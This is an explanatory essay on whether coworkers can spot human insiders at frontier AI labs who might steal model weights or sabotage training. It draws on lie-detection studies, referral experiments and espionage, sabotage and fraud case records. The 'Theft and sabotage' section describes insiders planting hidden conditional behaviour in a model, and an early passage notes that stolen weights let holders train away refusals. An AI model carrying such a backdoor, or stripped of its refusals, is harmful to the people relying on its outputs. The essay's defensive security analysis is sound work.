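# Can colleagues detect untrustworthy insiders with access to frontier model weights?

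## What an insider could do, and what it means to detect one

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's systems or premises, such as an employee, contractor or intern. At companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some insiders can copy a finished model or change how the company trains the next one. An untrustworthy insider is one who would knowingly use that access to steal, leak or sabotage. Companies try to find such people by checking backgrounds before hiring and using software to log what staff do afterwards. Colleagues are another possible source of warning, since they spend their days with the person and see things that the software doesn't record. The value of their impressions depends partly on how well people can judge their colleagues and partly on how many untrustworthy insiders there are, which is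 presumably few.

### Why a copy of the weights is valuable

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability, take up terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

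*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of all that spending without paying for it.

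Running the model is cheap by comparison. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would buy about 12.5 trillion tokens. This comparison is rough because it mixes two companies and two years. A thief would also need suitable chips and would lack a large company's economies of scale. But the gap is large enough that running the model would still be much cheaper even if the estimate were off by a lot.

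The developer also can't control a stolen copy. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a company can no longer monitor how a model is used once someone runs it on their own machines, and that whoever holds the weights can train away the model's refusals. A stolen model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the developer releases a better one.

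The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two sources seem to differ mainly on whether a leak counts as theft.

### Theft and sabotage

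An insider could tamper with a model's training as well as steal its weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that companies and governments have given far less attention to tampering, which breaches a model's integrity, than to theft, which breaches its confidentiality. A saboteur might simply make the model worse, which ordinary performance tests would probably reveal. Or the saboteur might plant behavior that serves an outside interest, such as writing insecure software only under certain conditions. Every test the company runs can miss behavior like this. Outsiders can attempt some of this by putting tainted text on the public web, but they cannot control whether it gets through the company's filters. An employee can read those filters and can also access the private data that companies use in the later stages of training.

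The two harms require different access. To steal the weights, a person must be able to read them in full. Staff use the weights to train the model, experiment on it, run it inside the company and serve it to customers, and the administrators of those systems may be able to access them too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that many people end up with access because training involves so many teams. Most of them may not need full access. RAND argues that a restricted interface, which lets staff use the weights without copying them, would serve most purposes. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether the number of people with access must be cut to the low tens.

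To sabotage a model, a person needs training access, which is permission to change the data, code or settings used to train it. Engineers who write training code have this access, as do the staff who select and clean data and the researchers who run the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne worry about the junior people in these roles because they work directly on the training pipeline with little visibility inside the organization, and about executives because they can often override security controls and pass off an unusual request as a business need.

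This difference affects what a colleague could catch. Monitoring software is better placed than a colleague to notice someone copying terabytes over a network. Sabotage can look exactly like normal work, such as a routine edit to a dataset, and the only colleague likely to object is one who reviews the change and understands it. Research ideas are even harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that people can carry ideas out in their memory or let them slip in conversation. Nobody can memorize a frontier model's weights, so a thief has to use a computer to take them.

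### Planted, recruited and self-motivated insiders

A planted insider works for someone else from the first day. RAND describes how a capable state can train agents to be strong candidates long before it picks a target, since many organizations hire on similar criteria. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a simpler approach by North Korean operatives, who have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. The natural defense is vetting, in which an employer checks a person's identity, history and ties before granting access. Colleagues have no earlier behavior to compare against, because the person was already a plant when they met. But they might notice that a new hire doesn't know things that someone with that résumé should know, avoids cameras and the office, or takes an interest in systems unrelated to the work.

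A recruited insider joins the company in good faith and turns against it later. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that recruiters hide who they are and tell a story that fits what the employee already believes, rather than openly offering millions, as employers tend to imagine, which a decent employee would refuse. An engineer who thinks AI should be open to everyone might hear from a group claiming the same goal, and one who thinks the company is too secretive might hear from a supposed journalist. Recruiters start with small favors, which they can later use for blackmail. Some states instead threaten the employee's family. In all these cases, colleagues can compare how the person behaved before and after being recruited. They might notice unexplained money, a new contact whom the person describes only vaguely, odd hours or visible strain, though each of these also has common innocent causes,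 such as an inheritance or a divorce.

A self-motivated insider has no handler and may be driven by a grievance, a strong belief, money, a plan to start a rival firm or, for an executive, power. Because nobody coaches them to be discreet, such insiders may be more likely to reveal themselves by threatening their employer or saying that the weights should be public. But strong opinions about how companies should handle AI are common among people who build it, and there may be no payment, travel or outside contact to notice. Colleagues may also have little time to notice anything. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a single insider could steal years of research in minutes.

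Some insiders have both a motive of their own and a recruiter. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working in American intelligence, had openly criticized US policy in Central America before Cuban officers approached her.

Security staff use "concerning behavior" to mean conduct they treat as a possible warning sign, such as rule-breaking, unexplained wealth or open hostility to the employer. A peer report is a colleague's report of such behavior to a manager or security office. A colleague could in principle see the signs described above, but it is much less clear which of them predict anything. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer write that practitioners struggle to identify valid signs of emerging insider risk, and that many customary practices in the field have little solid evidence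 behind them.

### The RAND security levels

How hard an insider is to stop depends a good deal on who is helping. RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-step scale, according to the most capable attacker that a system could probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
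| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's scale first addresses insiders at SL3, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system that stops at SL2. An employee acting alone is an SL3 threat, but one backed by a foreign intelligence service may be an SL4 or SL5 threat. The scale covers only theft, so a high level does not guarantee protection against sabotage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

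### What trustworthiness means

Trustworthiness, in this setting, is how a person behaves under temptation or pressure, which most working days don't involve. Colleagues mostly learn who is pleasant, who meets deadlines and who writes good code, but this doesn't tell them what someone would do if offered a fortune. Competence is even a reason for more concern, since a more skilled insider can do more harm.

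Trustworthiness also depends on the pressure a person is under. An engineer who would turn down any bribe might still copy a file to protect a parent whom a foreign government has threatened. The definition given earlier counts this engineer as an untrustworthy insider, though few people would call them dishonest. It excludes people who expose the weights through carelessness, although RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. Trustworthiness can also change after hiring if someone falls into debt, develops a grievance or is approached by a recruiter, so a judgment that was accurate at the job interview can be wrong three years later.

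Small doubts about individuals add up quickly across a group. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one would leak the weights is about 64%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident.

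### The arithmetic of suspicion

Any way of spotting untrustworthy insiders, whether a questionnaire, a monitoring program or the instincts of colleagues, misses some untrustworthy people and flags some trustworthy ones. Three quantities describe how it performs. The hit rate, H, is the share of untrustworthy people it flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of trustworthy people it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of people in the group who are untrustworthy.

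Suppose that N people have access. Of these, pN are untrustworthy, and the method flags pN × H of them. The other (1 − p)N are trustworthy, and the method flags (1 − p)N × F of them. The chance that a flagged person is untrustworthy is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both. N cancels, which leaves

**pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)**

Take 1,000 people with access, 2 of them untrustworthy, so that p is 0.2%. Let colleagues flag 70% of untrustworthy people and 10% of trustworthy ones. On average the results are:

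| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Trustworthy | 99.8 | 898.2 | 998 |
| Total | 101.2 | 898.8 | 1,000 |

About 101 people come under suspicion, and about 1.4% of them are untrustworthy. A flagged person is about seven times as likely to be untrustworthy as someone picked at random. That might justify a discreet check of the access logs, but it is nowhere near enough to dismiss anyone. The company also can't take much comfort from the absence of a flag, because if the two insiders are independent of each other, there is a 51% chance that colleagues miss at least one of them.

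These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the base rate at AI labs, and counting the people caught would not reveal it because, as the RUSI commentary observes, the best insiders may never be discovered. If 2% of staff were untrustworthy instead of 0.2%, the share of flagged people who were untrustworthy would rise from 1.4% to 12.5%. At a base rate of 0.2%, reducing false alarms can raise that share much more than improving the hit rate can. A perfect hit rate would raise it only to about 2%, whereas cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 12%.

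Wrongful suspicion is hard to avoid because each employee has many colleagues. If each of ten co-workers has only a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting a given person, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 9.6%. In practice co-workers talk to one another, so their suspicions are not independent, and a doubt that began with one person can spread by rumor until it looks as if five people reached it separately.

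The figures also depend on whether a flag means a private feeling of unease, a peer report, or a decision by the security office to act. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the people around a compromised insider usually suspect something, so it is critical whether they report it. If colleagues suspect 70% of untrustworthy insiders but report only half of those, the security office's hit rate is 35%. There may also be fewer false alarms among reports than among suspicions. If colleagues keep their weaker suspicions to themselves, the reports could be better evidence than the average suspicion.

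## How well people judge the honesty of those they know

In the example above, colleagues flag 70% of untrustworthy people and 10% of trustworthy ones. Those rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones for insiders at AI labs. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people recognize a lie. The liar is usually a stranger, but a few studies have tested friends and couples. Other researchers have tested whether people can predict who will cooperate in a game or repay a loan, which is closer to what a company wants to know about its staff.

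### Lies told by strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged the truthfulness of 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements by 16 speakers, usually on video with sound. Half the statements were lies, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges had no special equipment or training. Bond and DePaulo left out any study in which judge and speaker already knew each other.

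On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores for the 292 groups ranged from 31% to 73%, but they varied that widely only in small studies, where luck matters most.

The judges recognized 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. If those were the hit rate and false alarm rate for flagging untrustworthy people, a flagged person would have a 0.24% chance of being untrustworthy, up from the 0.2% base rate used earlier. The comparison is loose, because judging one statement isn't the same as judging a person, but a stranger's manner is clearly very weak evidence.

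Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to tell lies from truths. On average, people rated truths as more truthful than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those found in meta-analyses in social psychology. But an effect of that size can be clear in an average over thousands of judgments and still be useless for deciding whether to trust a particular engineer.

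Two common explanations for the poor scores are that people look for the wrong signs and that liars give off few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both with four meta-analyses and attributes the scores mostly to the lack of signs. If that is right, teaching staff to read body language would do little good. It also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A capable engineer who explains things fluently may therefore seem more honest than a nervous one who is just as honest.

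### The presumption of honesty

In everyday life, people rarely ask themselves whether someone is lying. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around this observation. The theory holds that people assume honesty, mostly without noticing, until something triggers doubt, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that doesn't fit the known facts or a warning from someone else. The listener may dismiss a weak trigger and go back to believing, but a strong one makes them suspicious enough to look for evidence.

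Levine regards this habit as sensible. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct, and checking every statement would make it impossible to work with anyone. But a rare liar can go unnoticed for a long time. Levine writes that researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims, though Levine developed the theory and so isn't an independent judge of it.

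If the theory is right, laboratory studies may overstate the share of lies that people detect at work. Experimenters ask participants whether a statement is a lie, and the question itself triggers suspicion. A colleague who hears the same statement over lunch isn't asked, and may never consider whether the speaker is lying. For the same reason, people should also mistake fewer true statements for lies at work than in the laboratory.

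In another respect, the laboratory makes lie detection too hard, because it removes most of the information that people use in real life. *Lie detection in everyday life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites a study by Park and colleagues (2002) in which college students recalled a lie they had detected. The students had mostly relied on information other than the liar's behavior, such as physical evidence or something a third person told them. People outside the laboratory can also learn what a speaker stands to gain from lying. Colleagues have access to much of this information, which the judges in Bond and DePaulo's experiments almost entirely lacked.

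### Whether familiarity helps

A friend knows how a person normally talks and behaves, and so might notice a change. But friends also trust each other. McCornack and Parks argued in 1986 that closeness can make people worse at detecting lies because it makes them confident that they can read the other person. In their account, this confidence strengthens truth bias, the tendency to judge statements as true, and so people miss more lies. A 1992 study of romantic couples by Levine and McCornack supported the argument, according to *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016).

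Suspicion can partly undo the effect. In an earlier experiment with 107 unmarried couples, McCornack and Levine found that making people suspicious substantially improved their accuracy under certain conditions. This suggests that partners know things about each other that would help them catch a lie but don't use them while they feel sure of the other person. Similarly, colleagues might recall something odd about a coworker only after the security office asks.

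Other findings about couples conflict with each other. Comadena's *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates* found that intimates were generally better than friends at detecting deception. In a study by Anderson (1999), described by Morris and colleagues, people either lied or told the truth about whether they found someone else attractive. Their romantic partners judged these statements less accurately than strangers did, especially when the truth threatened the relationship. People may miss lies partly because they don't want to discover them.

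Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield (2002) followed friends through their first six months of friendship and found that only those who felt close became better at detecting each other's lies. The study could not show whether these friends had become more skilled at judging honesty or easier to read.

Morris and colleagues designed a second study to separate these explanations. They recruited 45 pairs of same-sex students who had known each other for no more than a month. One member of each pair watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips on camera, showing real feelings during half of them and faking the opposite feelings during the rest. The other member then watched the recordings, along with recordings of a stranger, and guessed which reactions were fake. The pairs came back five months later and repeated both tasks with new film clips.

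Across the whole study, the judges were right about friends 61% of the time and about strangers 48% of the time. The 25 pairs who felt close and the 20 who didn't developed differently:

| Share of correct guesses about a friend | After one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 56% | 66% |
| Less close friends | 64% | 60% |

The close friends' ten-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The gap between their accuracy in judging each other and in judging strangers grew from 6 points to 28, and the statistical evidence for that change is stronger. But much of the growth came from their accuracy with strangers falling from 50% to 38%.

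At the second session the judges also watched the first month's recordings again. Close friends again scored 56% on them, so five more months of friendship had not made them better at judging the old recordings. Their improvement on the new ones probably came from a change in how their friends expressed themselves. If so, colleagues can't count on a similar improvement with an untrustworthy insider, who has good reason to stay hard to read.

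The friends' advantage at guessing emotions also disappeared when the person on camera hid an unpleasant feeling behind a cheerful face. An insider who is afraid of a handler or angry at the company would be hiding feelings in much the same way. The study's conditions were very different from espionage, though, since the students had nothing at stake and were faking reactions to films.

Working near someone for years may not make their lies easier to detect. In a diary study by DePaulo and Kashy (1998), people were more likely to discover the lies of those they felt close to, but how long they had known the liar and how often they met made no measurable difference.

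### Predicting what someone will do

A company cares more about what a person would do with something valuable than about whether a particular sentence is true. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested this on a small scale with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $3 and the other nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but would like the other to cooperate.

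Ninety-nine people talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a game in which each could cooperate or defect. After talking, each person predicted what the other two would do. The predictions were better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with the original and two other replications, totaling 702 participants and 1,368 predictions. One of their three studies found no predictive ability. Across all six, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the other person went on to cooperate as when that person defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If players wrongly expected defection from 20% of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean that they correctly expected it from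 about 35% of defectors. That is better than the lie-detection figures, but players would still miss most defectors.

The results depend on whether people know beforehand that they will have to make predictions. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes without being told that a game would follow. They then made 206 guesses about how the others had treated them in the game. Of these, 109 were right, compared with the 108 expected by chance. This setup looks more like ordinary office life than Frank's experiment does, although ten minutes is very short.

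The students seem to have based their guesses on their own behavior. In 87% of cases they expected another player to do to them what they had just done to that player. This habit would lead an honest engineer to expect honesty from colleagues. Players did not expect less cooperation from students who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of psychopathy, which covers callousness and manipulation, and in one of the statistical models they expected more. Manson and colleagues also counted four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face), but none of them predicted who would defect.

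### Ratings by people who know someone well

Longer acquaintance improves some judgments of character. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which people such as friends, relatives and coworkers rated someone's personality. These ratings predicted job performance and academic results considerably better than self-ratings did. *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about job performance.

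Connelly and Ones found that frequent contact made people's judgments somewhat more accurate, but that large gains required closeness. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and little with traits that carry a strong moral or social judgment, such as agreeableness. Honesty is both hard to see and heavily judged, so it is unclear how much closeness would help people judge it.

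*A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* tests whether colleagues know a side of a person that others don't, using 291 raters of 97 people and combining the results with earlier meta-analyses. Acquaintances who knew a person only outside work predicted that person's work performance better than the person did. What colleagues alone perceived added nothing to the impression that all raters shared, except on openness to new ideas.

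None of this research measured theft or sabotage. People who rate good performance can see some of it, but a thief will try to act when nobody is looking.

### Picking reliable people and keeping them reliable

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, tested peer judgment with real money. Lenders have long relied on a borrower's peers, on the theory that peers know who is reliable and can also press a borrower to pay. Either could explain a low default rate, so the experiment separated the two effects.

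The researchers worked with Opportunity Finance South Africa, a company that made small unsecured loans in KwaZulu-Natal. The loans averaged about 3,500 rand ($400) and ran for about ten months at roughly 4% interest a month. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the company gave 4,408 approved borrowers a card to pass to one other person. A successful referral earned the borrower 100 rand ($12), about 2% of the average referrer's monthly income.

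The company told a randomly chosen group of borrowers that they would get the bonus if it approved the friend's loan, and told the rest that they would get it only if the friend repaid on time. The second group had a reason to choose someone reliable.

After approving a friend's loan, the company phoned the referrer, and half of the calls announced an unexpected change to the reward. Some referrers who had been promised money if the friend repaid learned that they would get it now, whatever happened to the loan. They had chosen a friend with repayment in mind but no longer had a reason to press that friend to repay. Some referrers who had been promised money if the loan was approved learned that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. They had chosen a friend without thinking about repayment but now had a reason to press for it. The other calls were only reminders, made so that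 every referrer heard from the company.

Borrowers used 430 of the cards, and the company approved 245 of the people they referred. It later wrote off these shares of the loans as unrecoverable:

| | Chose a friend with no repayment incentive | Chose a friend with a repayment incentive |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason to press the friend** | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| **A reason to press the friend** | 4.7% | 9.2% |

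Losses fell sharply in both columns when referrers had a reason to press their friend to repay. Combining all four groups, Bryan and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. The combined estimate for giving referrers a reason to choose well is a 4-point increase in losses, also with a standard error of 4, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point reduction to a 12-point increase. The experiment found no sign that peers could pick reliable borrowers, but it was too small to rule out a modest ability to do so.

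The referrers seem to have tried to choose people who would repay. Those with the repayment promise turned less often to relatives and more often to coworkers and members of their church. But the lender had already checked credit scores and required a steady salaried job, and the referrers may have known nothing useful beyond that. People who came through a referral were much more likely to pass the lender's checks than people who walked in without one (55% against 23%). This could be because the referrers knew who was creditworthy, or because creditworthy people tend to have creditworthy friends.

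An AI company is in a similar position to the lender. It has already interviewed its staff, checked their references and looked into their backgrounds. A colleague's good opinion may rest on the same qualities that got the person hired, in which case it adds little. How much peers' opinions add probably also depends on what they have to predict. Bryan and colleagues cite a job-referral experiment in India by Beaman and Magruder (2012), in which peers did have useful knowledge. The coworkers they referred were more productive than the relatives they referred, and coworkers see each other's productivity every day.

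Pressure worked because the referrer knew about the debt and could find out whether the friend was paying. Colleagues can press each other in the same way over security rules that everyone can see, such as not moving sensitive files to a personal laptop, but they can't press someone to abandon a theft they don't know about.

### Trained and highly motivated deceivers

The liars in these experiments were mostly ordinary people whom researchers had asked to lie, and none had been trained to keep up a false story among colleagues for months or years. Levine suggests that judges beat chance only because a few people are very bad liars, while most show almost no sign of lying. He also argues that some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. An intelligence service can choose recruits who look honest and reject the bad liars, so colleagues who judge a planted insider by manner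 alone may be less than 54% accurate.

Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. They suspect that this happens to truthful people too, because anyone who worries about being believed starts to resemble the popular image of a liar. An innocent engineer who fears losing a job or a visa could look as guilty in an interview as a thief does. Suspicion formed when the stakes are this high would mostly add false alarms.

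An insider may also have little need to lie, and skill at judging statements doesn't help when the insider says nothing about the theft. Colleagues don't usually ask each other whether they plan to steal the weights, and a person can copy files without speaking to anyone.

The advantage of outside information carries over much better, because training that steadies a person's voice can't change what a colleague already knows. For example, an engineer may claim to need a dataset for a project that a teammate knows the engineer left a month earlier. A careful insider will leave fewer such contradictions, but the security office can check any that colleagues notice against records, unlike a feeling that someone seems dishonest. It will therefore learn more by asking colleagues what they saw or heard than by asking whom they trust.

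## What colleagues had noticed before insiders were caught

Researchers have reviewed the records of insiders who stole secrets, sabotaged computers or committed fraud, and counted how many showed warning signs and how many worried someone. These cases resemble the situation at an AI lab more closely than experiments on lying do, because the insiders did real harm and had a lot to lose. But the counts include only people who turned out to be guilty, so they are easy to misread.

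### Theft of secrets

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, has collected records on American spies for decades. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to anyone who had deliberately removed the department's material without permission, whether or not they passed it to a foreign government. It covered 83 people arrested after November 1985 who had been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. All but one were current or former service members, civilian employees or contractors of the department.

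Two researchers separately coded each case from public sources. Among other things, they looked for ten warning signs adapted from research on preventing violence. Sixty-five of the 83 people (78%) showed at least one. But colleagues could not have seen all of these signs, which include inventing a cover story and getting a foreign passport in case of arrest.

In 32 cases (39%), someone noticed worrying or changed behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those (28% of all cases) someone reported it. The observer could have been a relative or friend rather than a colleague. The observation may also have come too late to prevent much harm, since 11 of the 79 people whose dates are known had been active for more than ten years.

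The share noticed, 39%, is lower than the 70% assumed in the earlier example, but the share of observations reported, 72%, is higher than the assumed half. Both figures are uncertain because a report creates records that may come out in court, while a suspicion kept private often leaves none. The true share noticed is therefore probably above 39%, and the share reported below 72%.

Twenty-one of the 83 insiders told someone other than an accomplice or handler about what they were doing. Nine of the 21 told a colleague.

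Jaros and colleagues also checked each person against 75 factors that can disqualify someone from holding a US security clearance. Everyone matched at least one, but this is almost true by definition, because mishandling protected information is on the list. Problems that colleagues might see before any theft were much less common. Twelve people had a disqualifying factor related to alcohol, 12 to drugs and 21 to money. Money was still the most common motive, which Jaros and colleagues attribute to greed rather than debt.

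A larger PERSEREC study covers many of the same cases. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, examined 209 people, grouped by when they began:

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Passed information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
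| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |

Across all three periods, 155 of the 209 people (74%) passed information before anyone stopped them. This would harm a lab even more than a government, since a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Colleagues probably weren't responsible for all of the interceptions. Volunteers often began by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies of likely buyers. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 28 of the 83 people had at some point dealt with an undercover agent or informant.

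Foreign intelligence services recruited most of the 87 people who did not volunteer, but friends or relatives recruited 30 of them. The people who know an insider best may therefore be complicit.

Herbig's figures also suggest that dramatic changes in behavior are rare. Only 16 of the 209 people (8%) reportedly behaved very differently than usual before they began spying, and another 13 did so only afterwards. Unexplained wealth was more common, at 21%, but it may be a weaker sign now because 68% of those who began spying after 1990 received no payment.

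### Sabotage

Colleagues noticed saboteurs much more often. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), written for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in government and in industries such as banking and telecommunications. Before the attack, 80% of the insiders had worried someone through behavior such as lateness, arguments with coworkers or poor work. In 97% of those cases, someone at work noticed. Coworkers knew something about the insider's plans or activities in about a fifth of all cases.

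Motive probably explains much of the difference from theft. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents, and others saw 57% of the insiders as disgruntled. Someone furious with an employer may not bother to hide it, whereas a spy who wants to keep stealing has good reason to be pleasant and punctual. Keeney and colleagues also left out insiders whose main aim was money or the theft of information, so their 80% figure is weak evidence about people who might steal weights.

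Noticing these people didn't prevent the attacks. By the time of the incident, 59% of the insiders had already left the organization, and many got back in through accounts nobody had closed or with someone else's password. Most attacks came to light only when data looked wrong or a system stopped working. Only 13% were detected by non-technical means, such as a coworker's observation or the insider's own admission.

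The saboteur that an AI lab has most reason to fear is probably harder to notice than these insiders, many of whom were angry system administrators who deleted files or shut down networks. An employee who wants to plant hidden behavior in a model needs to keep training access and avoid attention, and so has good reason not to argue with the boss.

### Fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about fraud cases they have investigated. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Of these, 43% came to light through a tip, nearly three times as many as through internal audit, the next most common route. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of the frauds.

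That 24% is a share of discovered frauds only. If organizations never discover half of all frauds, employee tips expose only about 12% of the total. Frauds found through these tips had also typically lasted 12 months, compared with six months for those found through surveillance or monitoring.

Catching an insider after a year may be soon enough to limit the losses from padded invoices, but it is far too late for stolen weights. Fraud also tends to involve repeated transactions, which give coworkers, customers and suppliers many chances to notice something wrong. Copying a file leaves the original in place and creates no discrepancy in anyone's accounts.

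ACFE also reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral red flag. This is close to the 78% for people who took defense material and the 80% for saboteurs, but each study used its own list of signs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### The critical-path model

A sign of one kind of insider may not be a sign of another. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, by CPNI, then the British government's protective security agency, draws on the agency's own collection of insider cases and distinguishes between helping outsiders break into a network, removing sensitive information, looking up or altering records illegally, sabotaging systems and committing fraud. In *Science-based Insights for Understanding & Mitigating Insider Threats*, presented to a nuclear security workshop, PERSEREC's director concluded from such variety that no single reliable and valid social science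 model can predict which individuals will become threats (Lang, 2019).

The critical-path model is an attempt to describe what the cases have in common. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set it out in a 2015 article, *Applications of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which builds on earlier work by Shaw that Herbig summarizes. The path has four steps:

1. The person has predispositions, meaning a history, personality or set of contacts that resembles those of earlier insiders. Examples are a record of breaking rules and a tendency to react badly to conflict.
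2. The person then comes under stress. The cause may be personal, such as a divorce or a death in the family, or professional, such as a demotion. Even a promotion or a marriage counts if it takes a lot of adjustment. Predispositions affect how hard the stress hits, so two people can react very differently to the same demotion.
3. Concerning behavior follows, such as breaking workplace rules or security procedures. This is usually the first step at which colleagues have something definite to report.
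4. The employer responds, and the response can make matters worse. Ignoring the behavior lets it continue, while a harsh or clumsy punishment gives the person a new grievance. A better response, such as help with the underlying problem, may lead the person off the path.

Keeney and colleagues describe a system administrator at a defense manufacturer who was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the software that ran the company's production onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his coworkers, but he had already planted a logic bomb, a piece of code set to do damage later, and it deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. The coworker who gave up the tapes had seen the most important warning sign, but nobody seems to have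 acted on it in time.

The model fits sabotage better than theft. In 92% of the sabotage cases, a specific event or series of events, usually at work, set off the attack. Among the 83 people studied by Jaros and colleagues, a professional setback contributed to the decision to steal in 20 cases, relationship trouble in eight and a personal loss in four. Even if no one is counted twice, that is only 39% of the total, although public sources may have missed some private crises.

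Planted insiders fit this pattern worst, since they intend to do harm before they join. They seem to be rare in the defense cases, where Jaros and colleagues found evidence that only nine of the 83 insiders had sought a particular job in order to take material.

The model is a sensible guide to helping employees in trouble, and a manager who handles a demotion with care loses nothing if the person was never going to do harm. It is much weaker at predicting who will do harm, because Shaw built it from people who had committed a harmful act. Many others go through a divorce, quarrel with a manager, break a few rules and never steal anything.

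### Who gets caught, and what people remember

Insiders who attract attention may be more likely to be caught, which can make warning signs look more common than they are. Suppose that 200 people steal secrets and that colleagues notice something odd about half of them. If investigators catch 60% of those who aroused suspicion and 20% of those who didn't, they catch 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second. A researcher who studies these 80 cases will find that colleagues noticed something odd about 75% of them, although the true figure for all 200 is 50%. The sample is also least likely to include the most careful insiders, whom a lab most needs to find.

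Hindsight can also inflate the numbers. Keeney and colleagues worked backward from the damage in each case, using investigative records and interviews with investigators and company representatives. By then everyone knew who had done it. A coworker who thought nothing of an argument in March may remember it as ominous after an attack in June. Jaros and colleagues had two people code each case, which reduces careless mistakes but doesn't remove hindsight bias, because both coders know the person is guilty and rely on accounts written with that knowledge.

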